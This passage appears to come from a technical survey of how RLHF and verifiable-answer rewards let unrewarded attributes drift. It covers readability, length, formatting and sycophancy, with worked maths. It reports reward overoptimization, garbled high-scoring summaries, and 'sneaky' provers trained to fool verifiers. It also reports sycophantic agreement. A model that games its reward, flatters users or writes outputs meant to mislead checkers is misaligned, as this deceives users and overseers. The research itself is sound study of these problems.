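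Researchers could separate the explanations by showing raters the same pairs with and without reliable information about which reply is correct. Raters who still favored the agreeing reply when they had that information would be knowingly choosing agreement over accuracy. If they switched to the correction, their original preferences would have come from failing to recognize the error. But this test would miss harm that appears after the conversation, which raters would have to predict even if they knew the correct answer. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which a thumbs-up on a single reply does not measure.

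## Readable reasoning: an attribute that some rewards really leave out

Length, formatting, hedging and agreement with the user all affect a reward model's score, so none of them shows what happens to an attribute that the reward ignores. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers is a better test. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, not from a reward model trained on comparisons of responses. Readers want to be able to follow the reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they can.

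*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers started from a model that had learned only to predict text and skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. In mathematics the accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one, and in programming on whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags. The researchers left the reasoning itself unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

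This reward omits readability entirely. Translating every second sentence of a correct solution's reasoning into another language, while leaving the tags and final answer unchanged, does not change the reward. This follows from the rule, whereas establishing it for a reward model would require an experiment.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues do not report how often it mixed the two languages.

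### The language-consistency reward

To make the next model, DeepSeek-R1, more readable, the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They then returned to reinforcement learning and added a third reward,

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning).

Suppose a correct answer earns one point. A model that writes 50 of its 1,000 words in the wrong language loses 0.05 points, so mixing languages increases its expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The new reward still omits most of readability, since nonsense written entirely in the target language earns that reward in full. A model could also halve the penalty by adding 1,000 words of padding in the target language.

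Later in R1's training, the researchers added a learned reward for helpfulness but applied it only to the summary that follows the reasoning, to interfere less with the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the consistency reward to measure how much the reward hurt performance. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. They accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable reasoning.

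The full-size models' scores don't show how much the consistency reward lowers accuracy. Accuracy on AIME fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after training on the examples, before the consistency reward had any effect. The researchers attribute this drop to the small number of examples. Accuracy recovered to 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the consistency reward, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. On CNMO, a Chinese competition, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%.

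### How much the languages mixed

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured language mixing on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages.

| Model | Training after text prediction | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
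| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes checkable answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Checkable answers only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes checkable answers and the consistency reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

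In the Qwen family, the model trained on checkable answers mixed languages far more than the others. The DeepSeek results are less clear. R1-Zero mixed languages in fewer answers than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest this is because they always took the model's most probable next token. The result also depends on the measure, since R1 switched languages more often but R1-Zero wrote about twice as large a share of its tokens in the other language. The consistency reward is based on the share of words, so it may have worked by that measure.

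R1-Zero also mixed languages less than DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, on all three measures. Li and colleagues disregard the base model's figures because its output tended to ramble and often failed to stop. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell how much of R1-Zero's mixing came from its training. Neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched languages at all when the prompts were in English.

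*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing was most likely when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and that it increased with task difficulty. The paper did not examine how training produces mixing.

### Solutions that people struggled to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured readability more directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. As training continued, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer. Later the solutions became "largely unintelligible", although the answers were still correct.

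The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, allowing 45 seconds for each. The solutions came from the initial model, from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of this training, and from a second method described below. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. People judged the initial model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems that the trained model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's summary reports nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

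The second method added a reward for solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the larger model to produce solutions that the verifier scored highly, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool.

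By the end, the model was much more accurate than the initial model, and people could check its helpful solutions just as well. It was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, but training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was the same size as the larger model, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

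Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the written reasoning of newer models helps a weaker reader. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two small language models progressively longer parts of each and recorded how often the small models then answered correctly. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length.

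GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and repeated itself least, but it ranked eleventh for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for helpfulness. The correlation between the two overall rankings is only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a reward that ignores readability. Roytburg and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

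### Why readability did not reach its minimum

Kirchner and colleagues' result agrees with Theorem 1 about the direction of change, but readability did not reach its minimum. If their raters had been guessing, they would have been wrong about half the time. Doubled errors would reach that rate only if raters had already misjudged a quarter of the easier solutions, which doesn't fit the description of those judgments as reliable. In Li and colleagues' test, more than 99% of R1-Zero's tokens were in the language of the prompt.

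The KL penalty probably doesn't explain why R1-Zero stayed so consistent. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero, so the penalty did little to keep the model near where it began.

A better explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward has a ceiling. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on trading some of an attribute the reward omits for more of one it includes. Once a model always answers a question correctly, that trade can't raise its reward, and correct solutions earn the same maximum whether or not they are readable.

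The exact RLHF solution sets a tighter limit on how far readability can fall. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, strong optimization removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. Suppose half of the base policy's answers to a question are correct, and the correct ones average 80 on a 100-point readability scale while the wrong ones average 84. Even unlimited optimization would lower average readability only from 82 to 80.

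Kirchner and colleagues' initial model already wrote correct solutions that people could check, so choosing among its solutions cannot explain why later ones became unintelligible. Training must also have changed how the model writes solutions, and a way of writing that helps with hard problems can spread to easy ones, where it has no benefit.

### What readability might compete for

Theorem 1 also requires readability and correctness to compete for a scarce resource. One candidate is space in the answer, because a sentence that only helps the reader takes up tokens that the model could use to solve the problem. R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped, which suggests that the limit had been preventing some correct answers.

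But a shortage of space should produce terse notes, and both R1-Zero and Kirchner and colleagues' model wrote more as training went on. The human raters were short of time, since they had only 45 seconds. Solving a problem a second way may help a model catch a mistake, but it leaves the reader less time for each solution. Kirchner and colleagues did not compare solutions of equal length, so some of the raters' extra errors may have come from length alone.

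Models may also switch languages because a word in the other language is more precise. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model writing in Chinese used the English word "undefined", which is a single token. The two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. To test whether such switches help, the researchers prevented a model from using English when the prompt was in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 mathematics problems but rose on questions from China's college entrance examination. The researchers caution that blocking words may itself disrupt the model's reasoning.

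The legibility tax may be partly a product of the method, so it may be less direct evidence of competition than it looks. The helpful and sneaky roles shared one set of parameters, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is why the helpful role's accuracy fell at the end of each round. They also point out that the model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves solving to one model and trains a second to rewrite the finished solution so that it is easier to check. This improved readability without reducing accuracy, although the researchers judged the improvement only qualitatively and did not test it with people. If the result holds, readers can get a readable solution without losing correctness, but writing the second text takes extra computation.

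### Telling forced decline from wandering

Readability could also decline without any competition. Biologists similarly ask whether cave fish lost their eyes because eyes take energy that a fish could use for something else, or because mutations that damage eyes do no harm in the dark.

Luck in sampling is one way an unrewarded attribute could drift. R1-Zero's training drew 16 answers to each question. Suppose eight are correct and four switch languages for reasons unrelated to correctness. In about 28% of such groups, more than two of those four answers will happen to be correct, and the update will encourage switching. In another 28%, fewer than two will be correct, and the update will discourage it. Over many questions these effects mostly cancel out, and any remaining drift should go in different directions in different runs.

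Side effects of the optimizer could reduce readability more consistently. Updates that improve correctness may also change the model's wording, and the reward doesn't penalize changes that make it less clear. Most random changes to a clear explanation make it less clear, so readability could fall in every run even if clear explanations would have been just as accurate. The length bias in GRPO, the algorithm used for R1-Zero, could also make reasoning harder to follow by making it longer.

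Repeating a training run with different random seeds would therefore identify luck, but it would not separate competition from side effects. For that, researchers could use the Price equation, as Soubki and colleagues did for other traits. Let g be the readability of a response, ω the factor by which training changed the response's probability, and ω_r the factor that the reward alone would have produced. The change in average readability is then

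Cov(ω, g) = Cov(ω_r, g) + Cov(ω − ω_r, g).

The first term follows from the reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, it is zero if correct and wrong answers to the same question are equally readable. The second term contains luck, side effects and habits carried over from other questions. Li and colleagues have evidence that the first term matters for language mixing. Mixing increased steadily as a small model was trained, and answers that mixed languages scored higher than other answers to the same question.

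Even then, mixing might accompany good reasoning without contributing to it. Researchers could test this more directly by rewriting the first half of an unreadable solution clearly, keeping the same steps, and letting the model finish it. If accuracy did not change, the unreadable wording was not helping. They could also run the same algorithm with rewards assigned at random. If readability fell just as much when the model had moved equally far from its starting point, a trade-off with correctness could not be the main cause.

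A third test is to reward readability and see whether correctness suffers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes rewards for reasoning that a reader can check step by step and that influences the answer. Guo and colleagues' experiment with the consistency reward is a narrow version of this test. In mathematics, the model kept to one language without a clear loss of correctness, so correct answers probably didn't require its earlier decline in consistency. The slight loss in coding could reflect a real trade-off, but it could also be chance, since Guo and colleagues report only one comparison.

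## How far the drift goes when training is pushed past the usual stopping point

A reward model's score has no obvious ceiling, unlike a right-or-wrong reward, so training can keep raising it long after the answers have stopped improving. Developers normally stop early or use a KL penalty, so most of the measured drifts in length, formatting, hedging and agreement come from moderate optimization, whereas Theorem 1 describes the limit. Several research groups have deliberately optimized further.

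### Summaries that scored well and read badly

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. In one experiment, they trained several versions with KL penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare each version's summaries with human-written ones.

People liked the summaries more after light optimization against the reward model. With further optimization they liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

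The most heavily optimized version had diverged from the starting model by about 250 nats. Best-of-N sampling would need about 10^109 samples to reach the same divergence, so the starting model would practically never have written its summaries. One begins by describing a man who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of unrelated posts reuse the same misspelled phrases and strings of question marks. They are long and barely grammatical, but they still convey roughly what each post was about.

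The raters could see bad grammar and would presumably have penalized it. But the summaries they compared were mostly fluent, so the comparisons contained little information about how much to penalize garbled ones. A reward model can therefore misjudge how much grammar matters in text unlike its training data, even if it gets this about right in ordinary text.

### A larger reward model in place of people

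Having people judge every stage of many training runs is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

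One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a tornado highest, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it scored a pothole highest. The gold model gave the pothole 0.55, slightly more than the sponge, which illustrates that the gold model is also only a proxy for people's judgment.

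Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R closely followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and

R = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The score starts at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation. Gao and colleagues call the coefficients α and β, but their β is unrelated to optimization pressure.

For best-of-N, a is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and b determines how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. The slope is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats, or the best of about 150 samples. By d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain has disappeared. Halving b would double both the peak score and the value of d where it occurs.

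In the reinforcement learning formula, a is the gold score at d = 1. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data from up to 1,000 samples, later correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think that a and b reflect different failures. The proxy's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and a to noise in the proxy. If true quality and independent, normally distributed noise contributed equally to the variation in proxy scores, each extra point of proxy score would correspond to half a point of quality. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, so this kind of noise can't explain the peak.

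Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep favoring length even when it no longer helped. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete proxies.

The comparison is loose. The gold model labeled every pair itself, so the decline can't be explained by raters who couldn't see an attribute. A small proxy may have been unable to represent something that contributed to the gold score, which would be a form of omission, or it may have learned the wrong weights. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which is consistent with both. The gold score is also a single number, so the curves track total quality and don't show whether the decline came from accuracy, concision or something else.

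Adding a KL penalty did not improve the results. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A larger language model started with better answers than a smaller one but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in training runs, in which the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

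### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no method can raise average quality by more than

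σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

As long as K is the smaller term, the maximum gain rises with the square root of the divergence. The other term is a limit set by how few responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so they can at most be used to identify the best of those 2pM. With p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 8.7 nats, and collecting ten times as much data raises it by only 2.3 nats.

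In tests by Aouad and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Real reward models generalize from their training responses to similar ones, and the theory represents this only crudely, through p, so 8.7 nats is not an exact stopping point. But the logarithm makes it implausible that any dataset could support a move of 250 nats.

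Once the divergence exceeds this limit, further movement cannot raise the maximum gain, but the bound doesn't imply that quality must fall.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

Whether a KL penalty protects quality depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as

r = v + x,

where v is true quality and x is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c, however small. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

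Suppose a model produces a response with a reward error of at least 1,000 points 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This adds about 10 points to its average reward. If the base policy produces errors of at least x points with probability 1/x³, errors of at least 1,000 points occur in one in a billion of its responses, and the model's KL divergence from it is about 0.15 nats. With errors of a million points, one such response in 100,000 gives the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

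Larger errors in the reward are rarer, but the model needs to produce them less often to raise its average reward by the same amount. With a heavy tail, producing them less often reduces the divergence from the original model by more than their rarity increases it. Average reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. Nearly all the responses are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes, provided that quality is light-tailed.

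This does not work with a light tail. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the same 10-point gain requires about 10 nats for errors of either size.

Light-tailed errors do no lasting damage if they are also independent of quality. The factor e^(βr) in the exact RLHF solution equals e^(βv) · e^(βx). Because v and x are independent, the factor for the errors cancels when we calculate average quality:

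E_π[v] = E_base[v · e^(βv)] / E_base[e^(βv)].

Training on true quality at the same β would give exactly this result. The errors use up some of the divergence without improving quality, but quality keeps rising as long as the base policy can produce better responses. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of e^(βx) is infinite and no longer cancels.

The evidence so far suggests that reward-model scores have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and one model's scores on text from a Llama model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised average reward by only 0.026 points. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, so it can't rule out larger errors.

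If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, and one of their examples shows how that can make quality fall. In the example, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others, so the reward is correct on average at every level of quality.

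If we keep only the responses that score above a threshold, their average quality is 0.74 with a threshold of 1 but only 0.34 with a threshold of 3, because almost every response that scores above 3 is a mediocre one with a large positive error. As the threshold rises further, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better mediocre responses need smaller errors to pass. The example still shows that optimization can lower quality even if the reward has no heavy tail and no bias at any level of quality.

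### Length under rising pressure

Under the normal approximation, a feature can drift without limit. In the earlier example, length rose by 72 tokens at 2 nats, and the same formula gives about 800 tokens at 250 nats. Growth should slow sooner if the reward model's score levels off among long answers, as Zhao and colleagues found.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tracked output quality and length under direct preference optimization and two related methods. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting point. As KL divergence from the starting model increased, GPT-4's preference for the models' summaries over human-written ones rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning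 fitted this curve well. The least constrained models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

The researchers estimated how much of the change concerned length by measuring how well a response's length predicted whether training had made it more or less probable. Length was a better predictor in the smallest model, and in runs that stayed close to the starting point. This suggests that length is among the easiest features to exploit, and that other features account for more of the change under stronger optimization.

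Penalizing length did not prevent the eventual fall in quality and may have made it worse, so excess length can't be the only cause. Rafailov and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which direct preference optimization kept making responses longer after their quality stopped improving.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports similar growth in more recent reinforcement learning. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model with GRPO, and its average response length on a set of chat prompts doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and was still rising when training ended. Some of this growth may come from the way GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, rather than from the reward.

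*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with an English-language reward model made responses much longer than those in the reward model's training data. The responses also used substantially more headers, bold text and lists. Training the same starting model with a multilingual reward model made responses slightly shorter, so stronger optimization doesn't always increase length.

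Rewarding resemblance to human writing may not prevent length drift either. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) measured the distance between the lengths of a Qwen model's responses and those of the reference responses. In one run, this distance grew from 0.015 to 0.075, even though the judged quality of the responses improved.

In these experiments, response length shows little sign of levelling off on its own. Growth often ends because the developers stop training or because responses reach the token limit, as probably happened with Singhal and colleagues' Stack answers. Once many responses are at the limit, average length no longer measures how strongly the reward favors longer ones. The analysis plan in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) therefore treats results from any run with more than 10% of its responses at the limit as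 descriptive only.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that watches for this drift during production. The team tracks length, formatting and emojis after each stage of training, and compares how often these features appear in preferred and rejected responses.

### Agreement has a ceiling

Sycophancy behaves differently because its rate cannot exceed 100%. Unlimited optimization leaves only the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, so sycophancy should level off at the share of prompts where that reply agrees with the user's false belief. That share could be well below 100%, because best-of-N made agreement more common on some of Shapira and colleagues' prompts and rarer on others.

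Most measurements of sycophancy compare a model before and after training, so they can't show whether it has reached this ceiling. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares different kinds of training on the same data. Direct preference optimization made the open model OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses produced less than half that increase. Six methods that also used the rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as the original training. One likely reason is that imitation stops once the model matches its examples, while training on the difference between preferred and rejected responses can push the model further in the same direction.

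### A run that reached the minimum

Written reasoning can disappear almost completely when a model is rewarded for checkable answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Its reward depended only on the final answer and the format, not the reasoning. Toward the end of 24,000 training steps, the outputs suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The outputs then shrank to 9 tokens, just enough for the required format and the answer, and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its previous level.

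Training data, as well as the reward, can contribute to a collapse in response length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* trained one model with the same algorithm on different data. Responses grew longer with two datasets combined, but their length collapsed with only one of them.

The 9-token outputs match the conclusion of Theorem 1 almost exactly, since they contain as little reasoning as the format allowed. But the proof requires an exchange that raises the reward, and here the reward was about the same with and without the reasoning. The model may have stopped reasoning because its training became unstable and then recovered without restoring it. If so, the reward did not cause the loss of reasoning, but it did not favor restoring it either.

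## What happens when the reward is corrected

Correcting a reward can also test why a feature drifted. If the reward gave length the wrong weight, correcting it should remove the drift that weight caused. If the reward also omits or misweights other things people care about, those may get worse after the correction. Most of the repairs to length, formatting and agreement described so far can't test this, because researchers measured only the corrected feature and overall quality.

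### A long right answer against a short wrong one

Fein and colleagues also tested whether length could outweigh correctness in the five reward models from their hedging experiment (the OpenAssistant model and four recent ones). They had a language model attempt school mathematics questions 100 times each, then picked one right and one wrong answer to each question. The right answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same language model then lengthened the right answers to an average of 477 words.

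The table shows how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one. The last column gives the results after Fein and colleagues' repair.

| Reward model | Short right answer | Long right answer | Long right answer, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
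| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the answers were equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a bias toward length. The recent models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong answer higher on 19% of questions when the right answer was short and on 44% when it was long. Some penalty for length is reasonable, since 477 words is a lot for a school problem, but few readers would accept a wrong answer to save 300 words. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes.

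### How removing a correlation can overshoot

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from their training data. The formula r = c · g + h shows how such efforts can go too far. Suppose a developer adjusts the reward until its correlation with length is zero. This requires c · Var(g) + Cov(g, h) = 0, so

c = −Cov(g, h) / Var(g).

If longer answers tend to contain more useful information, Cov(g, h) is positive and c must be negative. In the earlier example, where each extra token added 0.005 to the score and the correlation with length was 0.72, removing the correlation would require a penalty of 0.0094 per token. An answer with 100 tokens of padding would then lose almost a full point.

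Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report correlations consistent with this explanation in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They had the same five reward models score 64 answers to each of several hundred school mathematics questions. For each of the four recent models, the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same question was between −0.02 and 0.03. By that measure the four models look neutral to length, although all of them penalized the longer rewrites.

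*ODIN* (2024) aims for zero correlation between reward and length. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, and training pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length head and train the language model on the other. In the original experiments, this produced better answers at the same length. In a later comparison that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a model trained this way gave answers of roughly equal quality to those from ordinary training, winning 28% of the time and losing 31%, with about a fifth less text (an average of 206 tokens instead of 261).

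### Projecting out a feature

Fein and colleagues' repair changes the reward model's internal values without retraining it. Write h for the list of values from which the model computes its score. For length, they averaged h over long right answers, subtracted the average over short right answers, and rescaled the result to get a direction p. They then replaced h with

h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 removes everything that lies along p. If the score is a weighted sum of these values with weights w, the repair lowers it by α(p · h)(w · p). For example, an answer that extends 4 units along p loses 2 points if w · p is 0.5.

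The repair for length raised the recent models' accuracy on long right answers and hardly changed it on short ones. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on long answers fell to about chance, because the repair removed its preference for length and the model had no other way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The repair also nearly removed the penalty for hedging a right answer. That penalty had lowered individual models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points; after the repair, the effect ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain. Repaired models usually preferred the right answer without a hedge when they could distinguish it from the wrong one, and with a hedge when they could not. So the models already contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a nearly uniform penalty had hidden it.

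Removing a feature completely is the right correction only if its proper weight is zero. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added an expression of low, medium or high confidence to each right answer. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence feature completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing half of it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10, presumably because that model's response to confidence already contained useful information.

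The order of a question's options is a simpler case because it should have no effect. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on mathematics questions varied with the position of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points. The repair reduced this to 4.3. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, so a feature can be hard to isolate even when its correct weight is known.

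None of these repairs lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than about 0.8 percentage points. When the length-corrected models selected the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with almost all of the gain coming from the OpenAssistant model. The recent models' penalty for verbosity was clear in the rewritten answers but apparently made little difference among ordinary ones.

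### Agreement has no single correct weight

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the four recent models scored that answer highest on 24% to 58% of these questions, and the OpenAssistant model did so on 63%.

They built a direction that separated agreement from disagreement, then removed that direction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 83% to 37%. On the mathematics questions, its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

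People want a reward to favor agreement when the user is right and penalize it when the user is wrong. A single weight on agreement can't do both. The correction has to depend on whether the user's suggestion is true, so it is limited by how accurately the reward model distinguishes true suggestions from false ones.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the text's reward score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that correcting the reward along a single direction could not remove this bias, because style is mixed up with content and its effect varies between prompts.

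### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also combine several reward models without identifying any particular bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs. The ensembles did not help where all the members made similar errors; for example, summaries still became longer.

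Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models each have an error with variance 1, half of it shared by all five and half independent. Averaging reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and adding more models can never reduce it below 0.5. If raters couldn't see an attribute, every model trained on their choices will have the same gap. Later designs, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, mostly reduce the computation ensembles need or make their members more varied, and neither change adds information that the comparisons lacked.

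### When a correction moves other features

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can redirect optimization to another, which they call reward bias substitution. The covariance theorem gives the conditions. If a correction removes a weight c on length, then for small β it changes the drift of any other feature g₂ by

−β · c · Cov(length, g₂),

where the covariance is under the base policy. Lamparth and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, which is exact if the features are normally distributed. If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, removing a reward for length increases confidence. If longer answers tend to contain more lists, the same correction reduces lists. At a fixed β, features unrelated to length don't change.

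Removing the reward's weight on one attribute can change how far the others drift if the developer trains until the model has moved as far from the base policy as before. Suppose the reward gives equal weight to length and confidence, which are independent and have standard deviation 1. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, each rises by 1.41 standard deviations. Without the weight on length, confidence rises by 2 standard deviations at the same divergence. With the original KL penalty β, confidence would still rise by 1.41 standard deviations, but the model would move only 1 nat.

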